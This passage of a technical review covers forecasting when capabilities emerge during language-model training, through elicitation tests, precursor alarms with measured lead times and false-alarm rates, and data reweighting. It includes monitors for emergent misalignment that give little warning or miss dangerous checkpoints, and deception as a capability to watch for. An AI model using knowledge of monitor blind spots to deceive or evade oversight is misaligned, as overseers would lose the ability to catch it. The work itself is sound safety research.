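A developer can avoid this kind of surprise with little extra work by recording the probability of the correct answer instead of a pass or a fail. When many answers would be correct, as when the task is to write a working computer program, the developer can sample many attempts instead. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes one such method, PassUntil, as having effectively infinite resolution. The drawback is the number of attempts needed, which at the first checkpoint in the table would average about 315 for a single success.

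Better scoring does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It used two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities). On both measures, the models beat random guessing only once their pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The formula above cannot explain this, because neither measure requires a string of correct tokens.

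Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, that chance decides whether a given run acquires the ability. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into a successful group and a failing group, with few in between. The two groups remained when they scored each answer with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any of its tokens. The share of successful runs rose gradually as models grew, but anyone who trained only one model per size would see a jump at the first size whose run succeeded.

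They found the same split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer and training 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some copies failed to learn the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Even a real jump in MMLU score can therefore be poor evidence of when the model acquired the knowledge that the exam is meant to test.

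### A capability that ordinary inputs do not reach

Changing a model's input or internal activations does not change its weights, so it cannot teach the model anything. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used both methods on small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models took numbers describing an object's colour and size and produced 32-by-32-pixel images of simple coloured shapes. They were trained on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested on drawing a small blue circle, a combination not in the training set.

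With ordinary inputs, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 steps, while others kept failing. Two interventions worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, but not before. One exaggerated the colour input, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The other added a direction representing "blue" to the model's activations.

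The exaggerated input failed on earlier checkpoints, so it was not enough to produce a small blue circle from any model. By step 6,000, the weights had changed so that the models could combine size and colour correctly, but the ordinary input did not yet trigger this ability. In the runs that eventually succeeded, transplanting the finished model's input module into earlier checkpoints made ordinary inputs work from about the same step.

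On photographs of faces, the gap was much longer. The model never learned to draw women with hats from ordinary inputs within 2 million steps, but from about step 500,000 it could draw them when its activations were changed. Tests using only ordinary inputs would have missed this capability for the whole run. However, these are image models with a few simple attributes, and Park and colleagues hypothesize that the finding extends to generative models in general.

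### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested language models after briefly training them on the task being tested (fine-tuning). They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and four tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). With only a few worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four, while the larger models eventually did better. With fine-tuning, scores started to rise at weaker checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data moved this point to even weaker ones.

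Their forecast extrapolates that shift in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on random subsets of the training data, from large to small, and fitted all the scores with one formula:

$$\text{score} = A\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B,\qquad E(D)=k(\log D)^{\alpha}+C.$$

Here $L$ is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $E(D)$ is the loss at which the score begins to rise. The other letters are constants to be fitted. Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should succeed without fine-tuning.

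The predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point on all four tests. Snell and colleagues then withheld later checkpoints to find out how early they could have made these predictions. On MMLU, they needed only models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model that showed the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

The method is less dependable than it looks. Loss falls so slowly late in training that a difference of 0.1 nats can span a large part of a run. On GSM8K, one prediction failed between two that succeeded. On some tests, the results also depended heavily on the smallest fine-tuning sets. Leaving out the two smallest raised the error on CoLA from 0.06 to 0.63 nats.

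Snell and colleagues also used data from the 3-billion-parameter run to make predictions about larger models, which they checked against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs. They did not forecast a later event in the run that they were fine-tuning. There is some reason to expect the method to work within a run, since models of different sizes performed alike at the same loss. A factor of four would then mean a warning a quarter of the way to emergence, because computation is proportional to the number of training tokens for a model of fixed size.

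They also left open whether fine-tuning brings out an existing ability or speeds up its formation. On MMLU, a very restricted form of fine-tuning, which added only the product of one column and one row of numbers to each adapted weight matrix, shifted emergence about as much as full fine-tuning. Neither putting five examples in the prompt nor training an artificial prefix for it had a meaningful effect. An ability that needs such a small change to the weights is probably close to complete. But given what Zhao and colleagues found about MMLU, the missing part may have been the answer format.

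On CoLA, full fine-tuning raised the scores of every checkpoint examined, including the weakest, so a pass after fine-tuning does not indicate when the capability formed. On MMLU and GSM8K, the weakest checkpoints stayed near the floor even after fine-tuning, so a pass at a later checkpoint shows that pretraining had added something the task needs.

### How much further training can bring out

Some developers already fine-tune intermediate checkpoints to track progress. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes fine-tuning successive checkpoints on the same examples and running the same tests on each. The score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 36% at the end of general pretraining to 74% at the end of a second stage on more specialised data. The last checkpoint received three passes through the fine-tuning data and the others two, which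 may explain part of the rise.

Reinforcement learning can go further. The model attempts problems, and training strengthens the kinds of attempt that reach the right answer. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied it to checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on 50 billion tokens. After only 4 billion tokens, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, no better than always guessing the most common answer, which scores 2.6% according to Snell and colleagues. Reinforcement learning raised that checkpoint's score to about 18%.

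The safer conclusion from this result is that the model could learn to solve such problems from that checkpoint without seeing a worked solution. It doesn't show that the checkpoint already had the ability, because training continued until the scores stopped improving, and the model also became more likely to find at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of new ways to reason. Their pretraining data was also 20% mathematics, far more than usual.

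*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this more closely by using chess, where a program can check every move. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already ranked highly. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given almost no probability, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Lower pretraining loss predicted better results after reinforcement learning, so hidden ability appears to grow gradually during pretraining.

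Reinforcement learning seems to need a minimum amount of relevant pretraining data to draw out a capability. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could do artificial reasoning tasks in new contexts. Reinforcement learning failed when the pretraining data contained almost no examples of the new context, but worked well when such examples made up more than 1% of the data. This gives developers a reason to distinguish a nearly absent capability from a completely absent one, even if the model scores zero on an ordinary test in both cases.

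Failed attempts at elicitation are hard to interpret. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some of Bansal and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs hardly improved, while others that differed only in random seed succeeded. In one comparison, a failing run and a successful run had almost identical rewards during training and differed only on held-out tests. Testing a checkpoint with many attempts per problem takes less compute and offers some guidance, because the checkpoints that solved more problems this way generally did better after reinforcement learning in the same study.

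The pretraining schedule and the fine-tuning settings can also hide an ability. *EvoLM* (2025) found that intermediate checkpoints from a run of 160 billion tokens did worse than models that had completed a full training schedule on the same number of tokens, either 20 or 40 billion. A full schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end, which usually improves a model, and an intermediate checkpoint is taken before this happens. The best fine-tuning settings may also differ between checkpoints, so *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. *Amuro and Char* (2024), which found improvements during pretraining that only fine-tuning revealed, fine-tuned for a fixed number of passes through the data and acknowledged that checkpoints may learn at different speeds.

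### Borrowing attention patterns from the next checkpoint

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what a model lacks just before a capability emerges. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. There were four tasks, each with one main prompt:

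- **Copying:** supply the last token of a string that appeared in full earlier.
- **In-context repetition:** complete "atten" with "tion" after seeing the pair earlier in the text.
- **Pattern completion:** continue a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** choose the right one of two names, as in Dahiya and Blondin's experiments.

The date of emergence was the first checkpoint at which the correct token was the most probable one. These dates varied from run to run, even among models of the same size, so a developer can't rely on the date from one run to predict the date in the next. On the copying task, some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters did, as did all ten at 410 million. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average. In-context repetition appeared fairly early even in small models. The task with two names was much harder,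 and runs at around the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) often failed to learn it.

The probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose abruptly between two checkpoints, so these jumps did not come from all-or-nothing scoring. To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and replaced a head's attention pattern in the earlier one with the pattern from the later one. The head's values and the rest of the network still came from the earlier checkpoint.

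They replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. They left out heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token at every position. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, and smaller sets recovered less. In the copying task, two of these heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to the previous-token and copying patterns of the induction circuit, and the model needed both.

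So shortly before emergence, the earlier model could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. The capability was nearly present but still lacked essential attention patterns. The experiment covers only a short interval, since late Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which favours a large result.

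It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond one prompt. The ability to do the same task emerged at different times for different prompts. For copying in the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads overlapped on average about 4.7 times as much as random sets would, but only 1.4 times as much in one run.

Results on an artificial task support the idea that attention is the bottleneck. Each output bit depended on 8 of 16 input bits, so the researchers knew which positions the model should attend to. A one-layer transformer made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with an added bias towards the right positions, it learned the task in under 1,000. The language models in the other experiments all had fewer than a billion parameters and were tested only on elementary abilities. Nobody knows whether a complex skill would also be held back only by a few missing attention patterns.

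### What a pass proves and what it costs

The less a test changes the model, the more a pass reveals about the checkpoint itself:

| Test | What a pass shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous score or many attempts | The ability is present but weak or unreliable | Little for a continuous score; hundreds of attempts for rare successes |
| Altered input or activations | The ability is present, if the same change fails on earlier checkpoints | Little computation, but somebody must find the right change |
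| Brief fine-tuning | The ability is present or nearly present | A few hundred examples or more, and hours of training at 1 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | The model can learn the ability from this point | Days at 1 billion parameters, much like pretraining a model of that size |
| Attention patterns from the next checkpoint | The ability was nearly present | One run of the prompt for each head, and a later checkpoint that already has the ability |

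By this standard, the diffusion models are the clearest case of a capability that was already present. The attention experiments show one that was nearly present, but they cannot give a warning because they need a checkpoint from after the capability emerged. Brief fine-tuning is the most practical test for a developer to repeat during a run, but it needs a comparison with an untrained model or a very early checkpoint. If the same examples produce the same improvement there, the fine-tuning has taught the ability. Relearning tests, which measure how easily a capability returns after an intervention, also compare checkpoints in this way.

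Using fine-tuning to test for a dangerous capability also requires examples of the dangerous task, and a successful test produces a model that can perform it. Testing a harmless skill that relies on the same knowledge would reduce the risk, but someone would first have to show that the skill and the dangerous capability emerge together.

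## Turning a signal into an alarm with a known lead time and error rate

Before acting on a rising internal score, a developer needs to know how soon the capability is likely to emerge, and how often the score rises in runs where the capability never emerges. Gunner Levi Howe measured both in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, the most thorough test so far. Howe's language models were very small two-layer transformers, and the capability, copying repeated text, was harmless.

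### What counts as a forecast

A forecast needs a fixed definition of the event. For copying, Howe kept to a fixed threshold of 2 nats. An earlier definition, half of each run's own maximum, failed when one Pythia model produced an outlier late in training.

The alarm can go off only once per run. An alarm after emergence does not count as a detection, and emergence without an alarm counts as a miss. Blocked runs are training runs built so that the capability cannot form, and the false-alarm rate is the share of them in which the alarm goes off. Ordinary runs in which the capability did not form are a poor substitute, because some of them would have developed it with more training, and an alarm in those runs may have been right. The developer must set the threshold before looking at the runs that will test it.

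A monitor can be very accurate and still give no advance warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on material such as risky financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their monitor used the model's activations to judge whether a checkpoint was dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of its answers had become misaligned. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the median lead time was zero, because the alarm came before the change in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four.

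The error rate also depends on whether researchers count by checkpoint or by run. In the same experiment, all five of the safe checkpoints that the monitor flagged came from runs that later became dangerous, so they were errors when counted by checkpoint but early warnings when counted by run. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, found a similar gap in monitors that watch for repetition loops while a model is writing, where probes with almost equal accuracy scores differed widely in how much warning they gave.

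Lead time also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested an indicator on two-layer transformers learning modular addition. Their chosen rule caught four of the five runs that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps ahead, but gave false alarms in six of the 12 runs that didn't. A looser rule caught all five, with a median lead of 1,774 steps, but gave false alarms in 11 of the 12. A stricter rule cut the false alarms to three but missed three of the five runs that grokked. Any of these lead times would be misleading without its false-alarm rate.

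### Thirty runs of the same model

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it and some sequences were repeated later in the text. Howe varied the distance between repeats because the models in an early version of the experiment had learned to copy by position instead of forming induction heads.

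Across 30 runs, copying emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10, which happened before emergence in every run. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to emergence, and the range was 825 to 1,125 steps. The alarms went off in nearly the same order as the runs learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match).

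The training loss ranked the runs equally well. When Howe chose the best loss threshold in hindsight, the correlation was again 0.977. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before emergence, and in the worst case 25 steps after it, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally useful, and concluded that researchers should always report lead time as well.

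A third signal, the slight copying ability that models show before the jump, had no relation to its timing (a correlation of −0.03).

These runs were all quite similar, which limits what the precursor could add. Always predicting step 6,500 would have been wrong by at most 900 steps, and the precursor reduced that error to about 150 steps.

Howe obtained the 150 steps with split conformal prediction. For each of 15 calibration runs, Howe compared the actual time of emergence with the forecast, 975 steps after the alarm, and used the sizes of the errors to set the width of an interval meant to contain at least 90% of new cases. With only 15 calibration runs, the standard version of the method uses the largest error. The interval, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, covered all 15 remaining runs. The 90% guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the calibration runs, so a change to the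 model or its data could invalidate it.

Howe also trained 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without the repetition, so induction would have brought no benefit, and five used one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. The alarm never went off in any of them. In the ten runs without repetition, the previous-token score did not exceed 0.061. Howe had expected a previous-token head to form anyway and trigger false alarms. These ten runs were an easy test, because a model needs only the current token to predict the next one in this language, so a previous-token head is useful only for copying.

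### Blind tests, and a ratio in place of a delay

For the blind tests, Howe published the complete rule before training the runs that would test it, then scored it once.

| What changed | Forecast for emergence | Runs covered | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 blocked runs |
| A different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 blocked runs |
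| A new learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 | none |

The forecast in the last row has a different form because Howe had found, before the third test, that the delay between alarm and emergence could change with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A fixed delay had worked in the first two tests because their changes happened to leave the pace of training about the same.

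The ratio of the emergence step to the alarm step was more stable. Across 80 runs with different settings and languages, the alarm went off at a median of 84.3% of the time to emergence, so emergence came at about 1.19 times the alarm step. Howe noticed this only after seeing the data and therefore tested it on five new runs, where the ratios were between 1.16 and 1.23.

The interval was wide, which makes its coverage of five out of five less impressive. Its limits of 1.11 and 1.36 span the entire range of the 80 earlier runs. In the original 30 runs, an alarm at step 5,500 would have forecast emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480, which is not much narrower than the range of emergence times across all 30. The ratio is therefore most useful when a change in settings has shifted the whole timescale. If the settings stay the same, the fixed delay is more precise.

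Nobody has explained why the ratio is near 1.19, and it doesn't hold for signals in general. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much a model's weights depend on the order in which it sees two batches of data. In transformers of 150,000 to 1.5 million parameters, this measure usually rose sharply before grokking. But the time to grokking was 1.2 to 44 times the time to the alarm, so the alarm was a poor guide to when grokking would happen. The measure had also grown 30- to 50-fold in earlier runs that never grokked. The alarm goes off when the measure has risen tenfold and passed a minimum absolute value, so growth of that size could well cause false alarms.

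### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe next designed a language in which the previous-token head would be useful for something other than copying. The next token depended on the current token and on one bit of information about the token before it, so forming the head would improve a model's predictions even if its training text contained no repetition.

The simple alarm went off falsely in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, though none of these models could learn to copy. The slight copying ability that precedes the jump was also an unreliable alarm, misfiring in two of ten runs.

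Howe's combined rule raises an alarm only when the previous-token score and the early copying signal pass their thresholds at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs where copying could emerge, it gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning and ranked the emergence times perfectly. Howe chose the rule before training these runs, not in response to the failure. The rule also gave no false alarms in the first language.

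The combined rule gives warning before the capability passes its fixed test, but only once the model's behaviour shows a faint sign of it. A developer using such a rule for another capability would need a continuous behavioural score rather than a pass-or-fail result.

Building these blocked runs took several attempts. In one version of the language, the added pattern was too hard to learn, so it created no training pressure for the head to form. In another, there was so much else to learn that induction did not emerge before training ended, even in runs where it was possible. A useful blocked run has to prevent the target capability while keeping the other training pressures that lead its precursor to form.

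### Failures in the grokking experiments

Howe had developed these methods on 466 grokking runs, in which small transformers learned modular arithmetic and simple networks learned to recognise handwritten digits. In the digit experiments, an alarm that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before the networks generalised. The alarm failed when the training method changed.

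One of the combined alarm's signals was the overall size of the weights, which normally shrinks before a network generalises. Howe trained some networks with the weights held at a size where an ordinary network would never have generalised. An alarm based on weight size alone then gave no warning, and the combined alarm failed too. The new training method disrupted the signals that had kept the combined alarm's false alarms low. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in other experiments.

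Howe recovered most of the warning time by combining that probe with a range of weight sizes that earlier experiments had shown to permit generalisation. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events. It worked because the range came from an understanding of the mechanism rather than from fitting thresholds to the undisturbed runs. Thresholds fitted to the arithmetic task did not work on the digits, and vice versa.

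Every intervention changes the training method, so an alarm calibrated on runs without interventions might stop working as soon as a developer acts on it. If the alarm then stayed silent, the developer could not conclude that the intervention had succeeded.

On the arithmetic task, Howe found no rule that kept the false-alarm rate at or below 5%. Some networks had learned a coherent but wrong structure, and they showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before they generalised. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) describes one way to produce such a network, which is to add a term to the training objective that encourages the model to group numbers by size. The model can learn this pattern, but the task needs a different one, and only one of 15 runs generalised. It would be hard to tell these runs from successful ones with a monitor that measures only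 how much structure has formed.

### Predicting the date from the training configuration

Some of the timing is predictable before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of text sequences per step) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens in each sequence). They fitted a formula to 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the prefix-matching score, the number of steps before induction heads begin to form is approximately

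$$U\approx 575{,}000\;B^{-0.369}\,C^{-0.616}.$$

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads appear after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens, because each step uses twice as many tokens. Model size made no significant difference. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to four-fifths of the models and used it to predict the rest, it explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

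The formula gives the same date for all runs with the same batch and context size, so it cannot predict which of Howe's 30 models would learn to copy first. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three random seeds and found that the date typically varied by 2% to 16%.

The Pythia models provide a rough check. They were trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context size of 2,048, for which the formula gives about 410 steps, or roughly 0.9 billion tokens. Induction appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, so the formula was at least 100 steps early, even though Pythia models were among those used to fit it. The formula also implies that models of different sizes acquire induction at about the same time, and all five Pythia training runs in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* did acquire it between the same two checkpoints.

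That agreement also means these runs can show only whether the precursor comes first, not whether it predicts differences between runs. It came first in all seven public runs that Howe examined. In four of the five Pythia runs, it also gave an earlier alarm than the best loss threshold.

The ratio of 1.19 remains untested on public models because their checkpoints are too far apart. In OLMo-2, the two relevant measurements are 20 billion tokens apart, so the delay could be very short or long.

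*PolyPythias* (2025) partly fills this gap. It added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, bringing it to ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Researchers could use them to test forecasts of abilities that emerge later in training, when the gaps between checkpoints are small compared with the training already done. They include no blocked runs, so they cannot provide a false-alarm rate.

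A developer can use the configuration to estimate in advance when the capability will emerge and save more checkpoints around that time, then use the precursor to narrow the forecast during the run. Both methods depend on having watched the same capability emerge in earlier models.

### How often to check: an illustrative calculation

Suppose that Howe's interval of 1.11 to 1.36 applied to a much larger model, which nobody has tested. An alarm at 2.0 trillion tokens would then point to emergence between

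$$1.11\times2.0=2.22\quad\text{and}\quad1.36\times2.0=2.72\ \text{trillion tokens}.$$

That appears to leave 220 to 720 billion tokens in which to act. If the developer checks the model every 250 billion tokens, the next checks fall at 2.25, 2.50 and 2.75 trillion. The capability would emerge before the next check at the early end of the forecast, and after two more checks at the late end.

The situation is actually worse, because the precursor may have crossed its threshold at any time since the previous check. If it crossed just after 1.75 trillion tokens, the capability could emerge as early as $1.11\times1.75=1.94$ trillion, so it could already be present when the alarm goes off.

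| Time between checks | When the precursor crossed | Earliest emergence | Shortest warning after an alarm at 2.0 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 billion tokens | 1.75 to 2.0 trillion | 1.94 trillion | none |
| 100 billion tokens | 1.90 to 2.0 trillion | 2.11 trillion | 109 billion tokens |
| 50 billion tokens | 1.95 to 2.0 trillion | 2.16 trillion | 165 billion tokens |

To be sure of any warning, the developer must run each check before the token count has grown by 11% since the last one. Checking at every 5% increase would also leave time for a second measurement to confirm the alarm. That schedule requires about 190 checks between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, most of them early in the run. A check takes little compute if it only measures attention scores, but much more if it includes fine-tuning.

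### What zero false alarms in 33 runs allows: an illustrative calculation

Counting those from the blind tests and the trap language, Howe trained 33 blocked runs, and the correct form of the alarm never went off in any of them. The true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

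$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the same approximation for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For 33 runs it gives an upper limit of about 9%, though the true rate may be much lower. But only ten of the runs used the trap language, which was the hardest test. For those ten alone, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 26%.

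A rate of 9% might be acceptable for one alarm, but a developer would probably watch for many capabilities. Suppose there are 50, each with its own alarm, and none of them emerges during the run. If the alarms are independent, the results are as follows:

| False-alarm rate per capability | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one | Blocked runs needed, with no alarms, to show the rate is this low |
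|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4.5 | 99% | 33 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 5% | 3,000 |

At 9%, the developer should expect four or five false alarms in every run. If one of the 50 capabilities really were forming and its alarm worked, only about 18% of the alarms would be correct on average. Stopping training at every alarm would be impractical. An alarm could still justify a test that takes more compute, such as brief fine-tuning, to separate real cases from false ones.

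The last column applies to each capability separately, so showing a rate of 0.1% for each of the 50 could take 150,000 blocked runs. Alarms that respond to the same internal changes would tend to go off together, which would reduce the chance of at least one false alarm but not the expected number of false alarms.

### What dangerous capabilities lack

Most dangerous capabilities have no known circuit, so they have no known precursor. Howe's method can measure how well a proposed precursor works, but it cannot find one. Howe tried a general-purpose spectral probe as a substitute, but it failed its confirmation test.

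Even a plausible precursor may behave like the previous-token head in the trap language. Hubinger suggested watching for long-range planning as a precursor of deception. But planning is also useful for programming, mathematics and games, so an alarm based on planning alone would probably go off in many models that never deceive. Measuring that false-alarm rate would require models that can plan but cannot learn to deceive, and nobody knows how to train them. The rate is easier to measure when the unwanted capability is a body of knowledge. A developer can remove texts about dangerous pathogens from the training data, keep the rest of biology, and see whether the alarm still goes off.

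Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing that larger developers could take from the study. All 118 of Howe's language-model runs fitted on one consumer graphics card, but the computation required would grow with model size. If a developer needed 30 ordinary runs and 33 blocked ones, each using 1% as much computation as the main run, calibration would increase total computation by 63%.

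Developers usually train a model only once at its full size, so they would have to calibrate the alarm on smaller models and assume that it carries over. Aoyama and colleagues give some support for this assumption, since they found that model size did not affect when induction heads formed. Nghiem and colleagues had less encouraging results when they applied monitors calibrated on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to two models with 14 billion. The monitors worked well on Phi-4, but on a Qwen model, the type of monitor that had been most accurate before missed every dangerous checkpoint. Recalibrating it on the Qwen model's own fine-tuning runs reduced the misses to 16%, but a developer with a single pretraining run has no such runs.

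## Reweighting the training examples that build a circuit

The least disruptive response to an alarm is to keep training and change what the model learns from. Data reweighting changes how often chosen examples appear, or how much they count towards the loss. If the target is a circuit, the developer must first find the examples that build it. These may have no subject in common, in which case filtering by subject would miss many of them. Most of the experiments concern the induction circuit, in models with 3 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

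### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more, without training the model again. Suppose the weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over the training set. If an example $z$ then gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves, and to a first approximation the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

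The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so giving $z$ extra weight moves the model's parameters towards a lower loss on $z$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The parameters move further in directions where the average loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply.

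Any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the weights then changes at the rate

$$\mathcal I(z,f)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).$$

If $f$ measures the strength of a circuit, a positive score means that more weight on $z$ would strengthen it.

In practice the scores are rough. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, about 26 quadrillion for a model with 160 million parameters, so researchers use a layer-by-layer approximation. The formula, like the local learning coefficient, strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss. Researchers can check a ranking by retraining the model with the top examples removed or repeated.

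### Tracing one attention head to its training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, restricted the formula to one component of a model:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_c}f_{\text{probe}}^{\top}\,\hat H_{\theta_c}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_c}\ell(z).$$

Here $\theta_c$ contains only the component's weights, $\hat H_{\theta_c}$ is the approximate Hessian for those weights, and $f_{\text{probe}}$ measures how well the component does its job. For a previous-token head, the probe is the head's average attention to the preceding token in random sequences. For an induction head, the probe is how strongly the head's output promotes the correct token when a random sequence repeats. A probe that measured only where the induction head attended selected less effective examples.

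Using only one component's weights keeps the calculation manageable. It took 47 GPU-hours for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 384 for a model with 7 billion parameters. But the calculation ignores indirect effects. If a training example strengthens the previous-token head, whose output the induction head uses, the induction head's ranking doesn't count that effect.

Chen, Luo and Pan tested the rankings by retraining the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. They kept the original settings and data order and changed the data only around the time the heads formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, this window ran from step 1,000 to step 1,999 and contained about a million sequences. In some runs they effectively deleted the highest-scoring sequences by preventing them from affecting the weights. They deleted at most 10% of the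 sequences in a window, and only 1.4% for the previous-token head in the largest model. In other runs they inserted extra copies of the highest-scoring sequences, usually shortly before the heads formed.

Deleting the top-ranked sequences delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random sequences had no such effect. The top sequences for induction were full of repeated strings and included XML settings files, program code, LaTeX, database records and gibberish. The repeated strings alone did not explain the effect, because control sequences with the same repeated two- and three-token strings, matched for subject area and predictability, sped up the induction head's formation less.

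Sequences chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so a developer who changes the data does not need an up-to-date list of the heads in the circuit.

The experiments still relied on hindsight, since the researchers knew the formation window from a completed run. Two results suggest a developer could prepare in advance. High-scoring sequences from before, during or after the steepest rise all strengthened the head more than random sequences did when substituted into the same 100 steps. Chen, Luo and Pan also had a language model turn the top 2,000 sequences from the 14-million-parameter run into about 900 templates for artificial text. Adding this text raised the induction score at the end of the window by 10% to 16% in all four models. In the largest model, these templates worked better than templates made from its own top sequences. However, this test only promoted the circuit,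 and removing matching text from a larger model's corpus might not suppress it equally well.

### Why the heads caught up

The runs with deleted data eventually reached about the same head scores as the others. Because the data was deleted only during the formation window, these runs don't show what permanent deletion would have done. But the influence scores suggest why deleting a tenth of the data was not enough to prevent induction heads from forming. In the smallest model, the top 10% of sequences contributed at most half of the total positive influence, so the remaining data still promoted induction. Some sequences had negative influence, but the positive scores outweighed the negative ones throughout the window.

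In another run, Chen, Luo and Pan masked 95% of the sequences at random, and the induction heads still strengthened. Random masking leaves the mix of text unchanged, so the remaining 5% still pushed the model's weights in the same average direction, but with more noise. The result rules out that the circuit depends on a few special examples, but it does not show that the circuit would survive losing the most influential 95%.

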